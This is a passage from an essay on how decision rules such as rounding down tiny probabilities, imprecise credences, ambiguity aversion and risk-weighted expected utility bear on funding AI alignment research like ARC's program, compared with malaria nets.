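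Rethink Priorities has a different argument for rounding down, which is that we may treat a very small probability as zero if we can't distinguish it from zero with the evidence we have. A gambler at a well-regulated casino knows that a roulette wheel has a 1 in 38 chance of landing on 12. Nobody has that kind of knowledge about the chance that a mugger is honest, because it depends on what the world is like. Rethink Priorities takes no position on whether we may also ignore a known chance of the same size.

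Evidence can be too imprecise to distinguish one tiny probability from another, just as someone with a ruler marked only in centimetres can see that a board is between 10 and 11 cm wide but not whether it is 10.4 or 10.6. Monton gives a similar example about muggers. Suppose one mugger offers $1 billion for a wallet containing $1, and someone thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that he will pay. If they refuse, a second mugger might offer $2 billion. Whether to accept the first offer then depends on whether the chance of the second is above or below 1 in 2 billion, and nobody has evidence that precise.

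This makes the threshold less arbitrary, because it depends on the quality of the evidence. Someone still has to decide how unclear the evidence must be before rounding down to zero. The argument also doesn't explain why we should choose zero rather than the middle of the plausible range. Rethink Priorities answers that a person may act on any number the evidence allows, and that practical reasons can settle which one. If someone thinks a missile's chance of stopping an asteroid is between zero and 1 in 900 million, rounding down looks reckless, because wasting a missile is far less bad than losing the world. Rounding down is easier to defend when there are several tiny chances of both benefit and harm, including the chance that a terrorist steals the missile and knocks the asteroid towards Earth.

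Rethink Priorities gives no general threshold for ignoring small probabilities. At one point it uses 1 in 100,000, a quarter of the worked grant's chance, as an example of a probability that someone might round to zero. Most of its examples are close to one in a billion.

The small size of the worked grant's chance, 1 in 25,000, is a poor reason to round it down to zero. The figure comes from multiplying four factors between 10% and 50%, then dividing by 100 because the grant pays for a hundredth of the program. Evidence about those factors can be weak, and two of them are invented, but none is so small that only extremely precise evidence could distinguish it from zero. Dividing by 100 adds no uncertainty about whether the research will work, so evidence good enough to support 1 in 250 for the program is also good enough to support 1 in 25,000 for the grant.

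A funder can estimate roughly how much a grant would reduce takeover risk without measuring the total risk precisely enough to tell 20% from 19.996%. Similarly, people can know roughly how much a passenger adds to a ship's weight without knowing the ship's weight to the nearest kilogram. The funder does need some evidence about the research, which for ARC includes its results so far, the arguments for its two bets, and the objections of people who have seen the work.

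The argument is stronger when applied to harm. Rethink Priorities warns against counting the chance that a technology will avert an AI catastrophe while ignoring the chance that it will hasten one. Raising the chance of a serious backfire from 8% to 12% can turn the grant in the worked example from beneficial to harmful in expectation, so a funder who took that risk seriously might reasonably say that the evidence doesn't show whether the grant would do more good than harm. But that doubt would apply to the whole $100 million program as much as to a $1 million share of it, and it would remain even if the chance of success were far higher than 10%.

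## Deciding when the odds are a range

Whether ARC's program does more good than harm can depend on whether its chance of backfiring is 8% or 12%, and little in the evidence favours one figure over the other. A funder who maximizes expected value has to pick a number anyway. Someone could reasonably refuse, because a number with so little support would settle the decision by itself.

### A set of probabilities

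Philosophers call this kind of belief an imprecise credence, and they represent it with a set of probabilities instead of one. Suppose a funder accepts the benefit of 0.4 points, but thinks the evidence fits any chance from 0 to 12.5% that the program backfires and adds 4 points. The program's expected effect then lies anywhere between

0.4 − 4 × 0 = 0.4 points of benefit

and

0.4 − 4 × 0.125 = −0.1, or 0.1 points of harm.

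The worked grant is responsible for a hundredth of this, so its expected effect ranges from 82,000 lives lost to 328,000 saved.

In *Maximal cluelessness*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen (2019) argues that when evidence is incomplete or conflicting, it may not justify any precise probability. *Should you go with your best guess?* distinguishes this from ordinary doubt about a number. A funder who says 6% but expects to revise it has a precise but unstable credence, while one with an imprecise credence suspends judgment about which figure in the range to use.

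Suspending judgment also differs from being indifferent. If a funder thought the program exactly as good as a safe project that lowers takeover risk by 0.05 points for certain, improving the safe project to 0.06 would make it the better choice. With the range above, the funder still couldn't rank the two after that improvement, because the program could be much better or somewhat worse. Some comparisons are still possible with a range. If the program's effect lay between 0.1 and 0.4 points of benefit, it would beat the safe project on every probability in the set.

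Not knowing the odds doesn't always justify using a range. Mogensen repeats an example from the philosopher James Joyce, in which someone draws a coin from an urn where every coin biased towards heads is matched by one equally biased towards tails. The coin could have any bias, but the person's credence in heads should be exactly one half. Nobody has found a symmetry like this for alignment research. There is also no agreed method for deciding how wide a range should be, and Mogensen admits that his own argument relies largely on intuition here.

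### Ellsberg's urns

Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) gives the classic case for treating unknown odds differently from known ones. One urn holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio. Another holds exactly 50 of each. A bet on a colour pays $100 if the ball drawn is that colour.

Most people don't mind which colour they bet on, but for either colour they would rather draw from the 50–50 urn. Ellsberg based this on informal responses, and noted that a nearly identical experiment strongly supported it. A small minority preferred the urn with the unknown mix for both colours.

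No single probability can explain the majority's choices. Someone who prefers the 50–50 urn when betting on red should think the unknown urn has less than a 50% chance of yielding red, and if they also prefer it when betting on black, they should think the same about black. The two chances must add up to 100%, so they can't both be below 50%. A range of probabilities can explain the choices. Suppose the chance of red in the unknown urn is anywhere from 40% to 60%, and people judge each bet by its lowest chance of winning. A bet on either colour is then worth $40 at the unknown urn and $50 at the 50–50 urn.

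This preference for known probabilities is called ambiguity aversion. In Ellsberg's case it doesn't lower the expected payoff, since an even-handed guess about the unknown urn gives both urns the same odds. A funder with this preference usually has to give up some expected benefit. The midpoint of the program's range is 0.15 points of benefit, three times what the safe project achieves.

### What the rules say about the program

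The most cautious rule values each option at its lowest expected value in the set. The program is then worth −0.1 points, which is worse than doing nothing. This would be true even if its best case were 20 points of benefit, because the rule counts only the worst case. Mogensen thinks rationality may permit such pessimism but surely doesn't require it. He also cites a proof that the rule can make people pay to avoid free information.

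A gentler rule takes a weighted average of the worst and best cases. If the worst case gets weight w, the program is worth

w × (−0.1) + (1 − w) × 0.4 = 0.4 − 0.5w.

If w is less than 80%, this is above zero, so the program is better than doing nothing. If w is less than 70%, it is above 0.05, so the program is also better than the safe project. Any weight over 50% counts as ambiguity aversion, so a funder can be noticeably averse to ambiguity and still choose the program. Malaria nets, at 200 lives per $1 million, are a much weaker alternative than the safe project, because they are better than the grant in the worked example only if the worst case gets at least about 79.95% of the weight.

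Other rules use the whole range instead of reducing it to one value. The liberal rule permits any option that is best on at least one probability in the range. The maximality rule permits any option unless some single alternative beats it on every probability in the range. With only two options, these rules agree, and both let the funder either pay for the program or refuse.

| Rule | Program or nothing | Program or a sure 0.05 points |
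|---|---|---|
| Expected value, using the midpoint | Program | Program |
| Worst case only | Nothing | Safe project |
| 60% weight on the worst case | Program | Program |
| 75% weight on the worst case | Program | Safe project |
| Liberal rule or maximality | Either | Either |

If all three options are available, neither permissive rule allows doing nothing, because the safe project is better whatever the odds. The two rules disagree if we add a rival program that relies on the opposite assumption, so that the two programs' expected effects always add up to 0.3 points. If one is worth −0.1, for example, the other is worth 0.4. On any probability in the set, at least one program is worth 0.15 or more, which beats the safe project, so the liberal rule forbids the safe project. Maximality allows it, because neither program beats it on every probability in the set.

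Permissive rules have trouble with a series of choices. Mogensen discusses an objection that the philosopher Adam Elga raised using a pair of bets, and it also applies to the two opposed programs. A funder who is offered one and then the other may refuse each, since either could do harm, but refusing both gives up a guaranteed 0.3 points. A funder who follows the worst-case rule and plans ahead avoids this mistake, because funding one program makes the other worth funding too. A defender of the permissive rules has to say that a series of choices can be irrational even though each choice in it is fine.

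*Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* objects that maximality jumps from complete indecision to a firm preference when the boundary of the set shifts slightly. If the highest chance of backfire in the set is 10.1%, the funder may refuse the program, but if it is 9.9%, the funder must prefer the program to doing nothing. Such a shift barely changes the weighted rule's answer. This is a serious problem for alignment research, where nobody could defend choosing one of those boundaries over the other.

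### Mosquito nets and Batkid

Mogensen uses maximality to question one of effective altruism's least controversial recommendations, that donors should choose the Against Malaria Foundation over the Make-A-Wish Foundation. Make-A-Wish grants wishes to critically ill children at an average cost of about $7,500. The Against Malaria Foundation could save a child's life for less, so it seems that a donor who wants to do the most good should choose it.

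Mogensen answers that saving a life is better only if everything else is equal. Like Greaves, he points to the effect of nets on population, though studies reach different conclusions even about whether nets raise or lower it. A larger population could strain the environment or speed up innovation. Any of these effects might slightly change the risk of human extinction, and if the future could contain vast numbers of people, a change of a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point could outweigh the lives saved now. Mogensen thinks the evidence is so unclear that Make-A-Wish will have the higher expected value on at least one probability function in a reasonable donor's set. Under maximality, the donor then has no reason to prefer either charity.

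He expects the same result for other health charities, and he doubts that work on extinction risk would fare better, because nobody can observe whether it achieves its ultimate aim. Adding more charities to the comparison might help. If the worry is that nets increase the population too much, funding family planning should be better than granting wishes. But a different worry would call for a different charity, so perhaps no single charity beats Make-A-Wish for every probability in the range.

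Mogensen doesn't insist that maximality is correct, and he is inclined to believe the usual recommendations are true. But he lacks a decision theory that supports them while taking both the distant future and our ignorance seriously.

For a funder who counts only people alive today, most of this argument no longer applies, and nets are again better than wishes. But the worked grant's range still includes both harm and a benefit far larger than that of nets, so maximality can't rank the grant against nets.

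### Effects nobody has thought of

Anthony DiGiovanni (2025) takes the argument further in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*. People are unaware of many possible futures and can describe others only coarsely. For instance, "misaligned AIs take over" covers many different worlds, and a precise expected value would need a probability and a value for each.

DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness: Summary of the argument, why it matters, and counterarguments*, sets out an argument that nobody has an impartial reason to prefer any action to any other. To prefer one action on impartial grounds, a person has to argue that an idealized version of themselves, able to add up all the consequences, would give it the higher expected value. DiGiovanni claims that everyone's understanding of the consequences is too coarse for them to argue this. DiGiovanni doesn't conclude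 that nothing matters, since people can still follow other values, such as honesty and compassion.

DiGiovanni points out that altruists have repeatedly discovered considerations that turned an apparently good action into a bad one, or the reverse, and he expects more. When he models an AI safety project, it is good under some reasonable estimates and bad under others. The range in the worked example covers only a backfire that someone has already imagined. Effects nobody has imagined would widen that range, and the range for malaria nets too. If he is right, a funder loses the impartial reason to support ARC but doesn't gain one for giving to nets instead.

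### Replies from defenders of precise credences

In *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, Lewis (2023) considers a simpler response to complex cluelessness, in which we estimate each option's total value and choose the one with the highest expected value. He notes that Greaves allowed this might be correct, while Mogensen calls a similar view naive. Lewis favors precise credences on practical grounds, because he thinks people make better decisions when they settle on a number. Forecasters do better than chance on hard geopolitical questions, and he expects the same kind of thinking to do a little better than chance at identifying better actions. Carl Shulman likewise thinks that coarser credences lead to worse predictions and decisions.

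DiGiovanni replies that this begs the question, because averaging results over past decisions already assumes a precise way of weighting them. He also doubts that skill at near-term forecasting carries over to the fate of the cosmos. That doubt is reasonable, but Lewis's reply is stronger for narrower questions. Forecasters could build a track record on whether programs like ARC's reach their milestones, but hardly on whether a program raised takeover risk, which matters most here.

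Nate Soares argues that people have to choose something, so they might as well act on their best guess. DiGiovanni accepts that the choice is forced, but says this doesn't give an impartial reason for either option. Another objection is that people who can't compare options are vulnerable to a money pump. A funder with a safe project worth 0.06 points could trade it for the program, then trade the program for a safe project worth 0.05. Maximality permits each trade, but the funder ends up worse off. DiGiovanni replies that this argument assumes people must ignore how they arrived at each choice. A funder who remembers starting with 0.06 can refuse the last trade.

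Richard Ngo points out that people also make ordinary decisions without precise models, and nobody thinks they are clueless about those decisions. DiGiovanni agrees that intuition can be trustworthy when people understand how something works and have often succeeded in similar cases, but he thinks neither condition holds when they try to do good for the whole universe.

Two more replies try to avoid the calculation. *A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument* holds that people could reach the idealized self's verdict indirectly. *A case for ignoring unawareness* argues that an impartial person can still make decisions with imprecise beliefs, and defends a heuristic based on simplicity. DiGiovanni's general reply is that anyone who proposes a heuristic must explain why it tracks the actual consequences.

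He also admits that if his argument fails, it matters where. If people may set aside the effects they are clueless about, he thinks they should arguably favour causes with near-term benefits. If they should always form a best guess, they need to include as many strange considerations as possible. A funder can't answer him by choosing whichever of these approaches supports the grant.

### Ambiguity about the world and about the grant

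The evidence for malaria nets is much better than the evidence for alignment research. In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) show that whether ambiguity aversion therefore counts against alignment research depends on what the funder wants to be sure about. A funder might dislike ambiguity about how well the world will go, or about how much good their own grant does.

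Suppose takeover risk could be anywhere from 5% to 35%, and a program would remove a fiftieth of that risk, whatever its size. A rival project would lower the risk by 0.4 percentage points for certain. The table shows the takeover risk that remains.

| Option | If the risk starts at 5% | If the risk starts at 35% |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5.0% | 35.0% |
| Fund the program | 4.9% | 34.3% |
| Fund the rival | 4.6% | 34.6% |

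A funder who applies the worst-case rule to the state of the world looks at the last column and chooses the program, because 34.3% is lower than 34.6%. A funder who applies the same rule to the grant's own effect chooses the rival, because the program might achieve only 0.1 points.

Aversion to ambiguity about the world favours the program here because the program reduces risk most when the risk is highest. It wouldn't favour a program whose chance of backfiring is unclear for reasons unrelated to the starting risk. If such a program could do anything from raising the risk by 0.1 percentage points to lowering it by 0.4, the worst case for the world would be a 35.1% risk with the program and 35% without it, so both funders would refuse. Greaves and colleagues say only that the amount of extinction risk is already extremely ambiguous, and that they see no particular reason to think trying to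 reduce it makes the world's prospects more ambiguous.

They illustrate the difference with an election. Catalina can improve the country's welfare later if she is on good terms with the winning party, but nobody knows who will win. She should befriend both parties if she wants to be sure of her own influence, but concentrate on the party that would otherwise govern worse if she wants to protect the country from the worst result.

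Greaves and colleagues argue that a purely benevolent person wants the world to go well and doesn't care about reliably getting a share of the credit. Aversion to ambiguity about one's own effect can also defeat a shared goal. Suppose two funders can each pay for either one of the two opposed programs described earlier or a safe project worth 0.05 points. If each judges their own grant by its worst case, both choose safe projects, for a total of 0.10 points. If they instead funded both opposed programs, one each, the total would be an unambiguous 0.3 points. The funders agree about the odds and want the same thing for the world, so the loss comes entirely from their concern with their own grants.

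### Buchak's advice for donors

In *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?* (2023), the philosopher Lara Buchak applies the weighted rule to charity. She compares a program that certainly adds 1 unit of good with one that lowers the chance of a disaster that would do 100 units of harm. If the second program lowers that chance by exactly 1 percentage point, it also adds 1 unit in expectation. If the reduction could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5 points, it adds between 0.5 and 1.5 units, and an ambiguity-averse donor prefers the certain program, even though the second can't do harm. Aversion to risk with known odds favors the second program in her example, so a donor averse to both risk and ambiguity could choose either.

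She also shows when such a donor should split their money. Giving half to each of the opposed programs yields 0.15 points whatever the odds, while either program alone could yield anything from −0.1 to 0.4. Splitting helps because bad odds for one program mean good odds for the other. If both could have bad odds at once, splitting would leave the range as wide as before. Splitting would therefore do little for a funder who divides money between ARC and ambitious interpretability, since both depend on neural networks being explainable. If other donors already support one side of a scientific dispute, an ambiguity-averse donor may do better to give everything to the other side.

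Buchak leaves open whether donors should follow their own attitude to ambiguity, the attitude of the people they want to help, or some objective standard. She also leaves open whether donors should think of giving as something they do individually or together. Thinking of it as something they do together would remove the conflict between the two funders with safe projects.

No major funder appears to use any of these rules. Open Philanthropy's staff gave each prediction a single probability, and GiveWell discounts weak evidence. Multiplying the program's best case of 0.4 points by 0.13, GiveWell's multiplier for deworming, gives 0.052, about what the weighted rule gives with 70% of the weight on the worst case. But multiplying a benefit by 0.13 can't make it negative, so such a discount can't account for doubt about whether a program does more good than harm.

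## What risk-averse rules say

A funder who is sure of the odds may still dislike taking risks. *Choosing a future for humanity* gives the example of a birdwatcher choosing between two reserves. One is certain to offer 10 new species, while the other has a 60% chance of 20 and a 40% chance of none. The second offers 12 on average, but many people would choose the first, and that choice doesn't seem unreasonable. Lara Buchak's rule, risk-weighted expected utility, permits it by letting people give worse outcomes more weight than their probability.

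### How the rule works

The rule orders the possible outcomes from worst to best, as v₁, v₂, v₃ and so on. The worst outcome counts in full, because the person is certain to do at least that well. Each improvement on it counts according to the chance of getting at least that much:

v₁ + r(p₂) × (v₂ − v₁) + r(p₃) × (v₃ − v₂) + …

Here p₂ is the chance of getting at least v₂, p₃ is the chance of getting at least v₃, and r turns these chances into weights. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected value. For a risk-averse person, r shrinks small chances proportionally more than large ones. Buchak thinks people can rationally differ about r. The examples below use r(p) = p², so a 50% chance counts as 25% and a 10% chance as 1%. The second reserve is worth 0.6² × 20 = 7.2 species, and the birdwatcher chooses the first.

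Unlike bounded utility, Buchak's rule lets someone value every life equally and still give a small chance of saving lives less weight than expected value does. In one quite severe version, which squares the chances, they need a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people before they will give up saving 10 for certain, while expected value requires only 1%.

### Risk aversion about the world

The rule might seem bound to reject long shots, but if the funder applies it to how the world turns out, it can favour them. Let survival without an AI takeover be worth 1 and a takeover 0. ARC's program raises the chance of survival from 80% to 80.4%, so the risk-weighted gain is

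0.804² − 0.80² = 0.0064.

The program's expected gain is only 0.004. A rival project that made the world 0.004 better in every outcome would gain 0.004 under either rule, so a risk-averse funder prefers the program. The program helps in cases where the world would otherwise have gone badly, much as insurance pays out when a house burns down. If a takeover would kill everyone, this funder values the grant in the worked example as highly as saving 525,000 people for certain, compared with 328,000 for a funder who maximizes expected value.

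The advantage depends on survival being likelier than not.

| Survival without the program | With the program | Expected gain | Risk-weighted gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95.4% | 0.004 | 0.0076 |
| 80% | 80.4% | 0.004 | 0.0064 |
| 50% | 50.4% | 0.004 | 0.0040 |
| 10% | 10.4% | 0.004 | 0.0008 |

If survival is unlikely, with only a 10% chance, raising that chance is more like buying a lottery ticket than insurance. The funder would then prefer a guaranteed improvement of 0.001. So risk aversion strengthens the case for the program if Christiano is right about takeover risk, but weakens it for someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky.

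### Risk aversion about one's own effect

A funder who applies the same rule to the good that the program itself does reaches the opposite verdict. The program has a 0.4% chance of making the difference and otherwise achieves nothing, so it is worth

0.004² = 0.000016,

or 250 times less than its expected value. The funder would reject it in favour of a project that was certain to do a hundredth as much good. Philosophers call this attitude difference-making risk aversion. It ignores how likely survival was to begin with.

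The grant in the worked example does even worse. Its 1 in 25,000 chance counts as 1 in 625 million, so the grant is as good as saving 13 people for certain. Malaria nets would save about 200 for the same money, so the funder buys nets.

A larger gift changes the answer, because the weight grows with the square of the chance. If returns are linear and nets always save a life for $5,000, the program beats nets once a single funder gives more than about $15 million. At the full $100 million, the program is worth 131,000 lives, compared with 20,000 for nets. A hundred funders with $1 million each would all choose nets, while one equally cautious funder with $100 million would choose the program. The choice therefore depends on how the money is divided among funders, and thresholds for ignoring small probabilities have the same problem.

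This attitude can also explain why people split their donations. Greaves and colleagues describe a donor who thinks each of two charities has a 50% chance of doing no good. If a full donation does 1 unit of good when a charity works, giving everything to one charity is worth 0.5² × 1 = 0.25. If the charities succeed or fail independently, splitting the money is worth

0.75² × 0.5 + 0.25² × 0.5 = 0.31.

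Splitting money between projects can raise the chance of achieving something without changing the expected value, but splitting $1 million between two programs like ARC's would barely raise it. With linear returns, half the money gives each program half the chance of preventing the same takeover, so the total chance stays at about 1 in 25,000.

Any possibility of harm makes this funder much more cautious. If the program has a chance p of preventing a takeover and a chance q of causing one, the rule values it at

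−1 + (1 − q)² + p²,

which is roughly p² − 2q when q is small. The chance of harm therefore counts about double, while the chance of benefit almost vanishes. The program becomes worse than nothing if it has more than a 1 in 125,000 chance of causing a takeover, even though its chance of preventing one is 500 times as high. A funder who is risk-averse about the world would only subtract the added risk from the benefit and would hardly notice it.

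*Better difference-making views* argues that this attitude therefore tends to favour doing nothing. Its example is an act that is just as likely as inaction to lead to a tornado through a butterfly effect, but in different circumstances. Suppose the act has a 1% chance of causing a tornado and a 1% chance of preventing one. The overall chance of a tornado stays the same, but the squared rule counts the act as being as bad as causing a fiftieth of a tornado's damage for certain. Since almost everything people do has side effects like this, a donor who took them all into account might never give to anything.

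### Research for the worst worlds

Some research is useful only if things are going badly. Christiano expects existing methods to fail in 20 to 30% of cases, and ARC's method is mainly a backup for those cases. Suppose a funder is risk-averse about how the world turns out, and that without further work the future is good (worth 1) in 75% of possible worlds and bad (worth 0) in the rest. Each project in the table adds 0.025 in expected value, but the projects help in different worlds.

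| Project | Risk-weighted gain |
|---|---|
| Makes every bad world worth 0.1 | 0.044 |
| Turns a tenth of the bad worlds into good ones | 0.038 |
| Makes every world better by 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Spreads the benefit over the good worlds only | 0.019 |
| Doubles the value of a few good worlds (2.5% of all worlds) | 0.0006 |

The second project, the backup research, raises the chance of a good future from 75% to 77.5%, which gains 0.775² − 0.75² = 0.038. The fourth project makes each good world worth 1.033, which gains 0.75² × 0.033 = 0.019. With this r, rescuing bad worlds is about twice as valuable as improving good ones, however common the good worlds are. Rescuing bad worlds beats a guaranteed improvement only if more than half of the worlds are good.

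A factor of two is a modest advantage, though. AI could also move fastest and developers could listen least in the worlds where existing methods fail. If that made backup research less than half as effective in expectation, a risk-averse funder would do better to improve the worlds that are already going well.

Risk aversion about one's own effect reverses the ranking. The backup research has a 2.5% chance of turning a bad world into a good one, which counts as 0.0006. The project that improves all the good worlds has a 75% chance of doing only a little good, but it counts as 0.019, 30 times as much.

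### When extinction isn't the worst outcome

The worst outcome considered so far is a takeover. *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (Pettigrew 2022) points out that a long future of misery would be worse than extinction, and that anything that helps humanity survive makes such a future a little more likely. It illustrates this with four possible futures, whose value is measured in years of extremely happy human life. The two long ones last a billion years, with 10 billion people alive at any time.

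| Future | Value | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Short and happy, or long and mediocre | 10¹¹ | about 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

A donor could lower the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000 and so raise the chances of the other three futures in proportion. The expected value of the future then rises by about a billion happy years, because the long happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one. But if we square the probabilities, the same donation lowers that value by about 18 million happy years. A donation to a charity that works for humanity's painless extinction would raise it by about the same amount.

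This happens because both extreme futures are very unlikely. Under the squared rule, the best future's 1 in 100,000 chance counts as only 1 in 10 billion, while the worst future's 1 in 10 million chance counts as roughly 1 in 5 million. The result therefore depends on Pettigrew's low probability for the best future. If that future had more than about a 1% chance, and the worst remained a hundred times less likely, the rule would favour survival again.

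ARC's program would lower the risk-weighted value of the future only if misery were far more likely than Pettigrew assumes. If a takeover is worth 0 and surviving futures are worth either 1 or −1, more than about 41% of surviving futures would have to be miserable. The program would lower the expected value only if more than 50% were. A takeover could itself lead to a long miserable future, in which case preventing it would make the worst outcome less likely.

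Pettigrew doesn't recommend hastening extinction. He expects many readers to conclude that something is wrong with the theory of value behind the argument, but he takes no side. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, think the argument doesn't support hastening extinction even for someone very averse to risk. People could instead work directly against the causes of a miserable future, such as permanent totalitarianism. If two actions reduce the chance of misery equally, the one that makes good futures more likely is better than the one that makes extinction more likely, whatever one's attitude to risk. They also doubt that everyone would agree to stop having children. Without that agreement, hastening extinction would require something like engineered weapons or a great war, which could cause the misery it was meant to prevent.

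This is a convincing reply to anyone considering extinction as a policy. But it also means a risk-averse funder can't assume all work on survival is good, and has to ask what kind of future the survivors would have.

### Whose attitude to risk counts

A funder's choices affect other people, who may be more or less cautious than the funder. Pettigrew suggests that someone making such a choice could either use their own attitude to risk or combine the attitudes of those affected, perhaps giving extra weight to the most cautious. In the version published in *The Monist*, Pettigrew argues that morality requires a risk-averse rule.

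One of his examples is a lead hiker who must decide whether to keep climbing in bad weather for a great view. The hiker can't consult the others on the rope, but knows a few of them would rather go down. Most people think the hiker should turn back, which suggests that cautious people's preferences deserve extra weight. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think a simpler explanation is that people shouldn't expose others to serious harm without their consent. That would also explain why nobody objects to a raffle ticket as a gift, although a cautious recipient might have preferred the cash.

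Future people raise a further problem, because our choices affect how cautious they will be. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine someone who can have a child during their turbulent twenties or a different child in their stable thirties. The first child would have an equal chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life, and would grow up cautious. The second would certainly have a satisfactory life, but would grow up to love risk. The cautious child's attitude favours the safe option and the risk-loving child's favours the gamble, so the parent chooses wrongly by the standards of whichever child they have. This is a serious problem for any funder who tries to adopt the attitude of the people who will live after a takeover has been averted, but not for one who counts only people alive today.

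### Rethink Priorities' comparison of causes

Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* applies several of these rules to real and hypothetical projects. It models cautious projects to reduce existential risk, which are likely to help a little, and risky ones, which have a higher expected value but are less certain to help rather than harm. In the model, the benefits last either 100 to 1,000 years or 10,000 to 100,000 years.

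Each score below gives the benefit per $1,000 as a power of ten. A score of 3 means at least 1,000 units, and a negative score means the project is worse than nothing. Units can differ between columns, so it is safest to compare scores within a column. The last column counts an existential risk project as making a difference only if it averts a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened.

| Project | Expected value | Risk-averse about the world | Also averse to ambiguity | Risk-averse about the difference made |
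|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky, longer benefits | 5 | 4 | −4 | −5 |
| Cautious, longer benefits | 4 | 3 | 3 | −3 |
| Risky, shorter benefits | 3 | 2 | −2 | −3 |
| Cautious, shorter benefits | 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Campaigns for cage-free hens | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Malaria nets | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All four existential risk projects keep positive scores under risk aversion about the world, but moderate risk aversion about the difference one makes turns every score negative. Even a fairly mild version, which requires at least a 3% chance of saving 1,000 people before giving up the certainty of saving 10, rules out all four. The squared rule requires a 10% chance.

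Risk-averse rules also lower the value of global health projects that are unlikely to succeed. Rethink Priorities estimates that a campaign for road safety laws has about a 24% chance of succeeding and roughly the same expected value as malaria nets. Low to moderate difference-making risk aversion cuts the campaign's value relative to nets by at least half.

The result depends on what a donor counts as making a difference. In another of the models, lowering the chance of a catastrophe is valuable in itself, and the donor is averse only to ambiguity about how much each project lowers it. The cautious project with longer benefits then keeps its score of 4, even with high ambiguity aversion, while the risky one falls to −5. A donor to ARC who thinks this way could say that the worked grant is certain to make a difference, because it lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.004 points, if that estimate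 is right and the research can't backfire.

Many of the inputs are guesses, and Rethink Priorities warns against reading the scores as real cost-effectiveness. None of the scores is for ARC in particular. The change of sign between columns is more informative than the size of any score, because it comes largely from the rules. Rethink Priorities doesn't find the arguments for any single rule decisive, so it plans to use risk-averse rules alongside expected value and look for options that do well under several of them.

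### Why benevolence seems to rule this out

Greaves and colleagues object to both risk aversion and ambiguity aversion about one's own contribution, but their argument against risk aversion is stronger. In their main example, a coin toss decides how good the world is, and the agent can change the result in two ways.

| Option | World on heads | World on tails | Difference made |
|---|---|---|---|
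| Do nothing | 10 | 0 | None |
| A | 20 | 10 | 10 either way |
| B | 10 | 20 + x | 0 on heads, 20 + x on tails |

If x is above zero, B is clearly better for the world. Both options give an even chance of 10 or something higher, but B's higher result is better, so B stochastically dominates A in its effect on the world. However, A is certain to make a difference of 10, while B might make none. Under the squared rule, B's contribution is worth 0.25 × (20 + x), so the agent chooses A unless x is at least 20.

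Groups can defeat their own aims even when everyone knows the odds, as the two ambiguity-averse funders did by each choosing a safe project. Suppose a safe project does as much good as saving 1.5 lives, while a risky one saves four people or none, and exactly one of the two risky projects will work. Under the squared rule, a risky project is worth only 1 life, so two people choosing separately would both play safe and do as much good as saving 3 lives. They would save 4 if they each took a different risky project.

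The preference can look strange even without a gamble. Greaves and colleagues imagine Jon, who can help after a landslide. If it is mild, he will save two people and one will die. If it is severe, he will save six and 14 will die. Jon hopes it is severe, because he will save more people. Greaves and colleagues compare him to a patient who hopes for a worse disease so that treatment can restore more years of life. Jon's hope can't affect the landslide, but it suggests that he cares about something other than the victims.

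Snowden (2015), in *Does risk aversion give an agent with purely altruistic preferences a good reason…*, concludes that risk aversion is unjustified whenever a person's preferences are altruistic. This is a stronger conclusion than that of Greaves and colleagues, who limit their objection to difference-making. They suggest that people who care about the difference they themselves make may really want their lives to be more meaningful, and they don't claim that this is always wrong.

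### Why a donor might care anyway

Wanting to have actually helped someone needn't be vanity. Suppose a philanthropist moves millions of dollars from helping malnourished children to helping farmed insects, believing there is a 1% chance that insects can suffer. An onlooker might object that the money will almost certainly do nothing. The onlooker gains no credit from either choice, so the objection isn't about making their own life meaningful.

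People commonly judge acts by what they cause as well as by the risks they create. If two drunk drivers take the same risk and only one hits a child, most people blame that driver more. Someone who judges harm this way could reasonably think a donation that saves a child has a kind of value that a failed long shot lacks. Utilitarians would generally reject this reasoning, since both drivers made the same choice.

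Looking for reliable improvements may also be a sensible approach in practice, because donors usually know much more about what their gift will do than about how good the world will be overall. This works for many ordinary choices, but it can fail when the main reason to give is that the gift would help most in the worst cases, as with option B or backup research. A donor who ignores the rest of the world would miss that reason.

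These replies make difference-making risk aversion reasonable for someone giving away their own money. They are less persuasive for a foundation that exists to benefit other people, because those people have little reason to care which grant helped them. Also, if the estimate for the worked grant is right, a donor who chooses malaria nets to be sure of helping gives up 328,000 lives in expectation to save about 200.

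A donor could avoid much of that loss by caring about what all the program's funders achieve together. Greaves and colleagues note that a group whose members are averse to risk in their joint effect can't defeat itself as the two people with safe projects did. But they also ask why the group should be limited to any particular set of people. The funders who together pay the $100 million for ARC's program are a large enough group for the squared rule to favour the program over nets, provided the research can't backfire.
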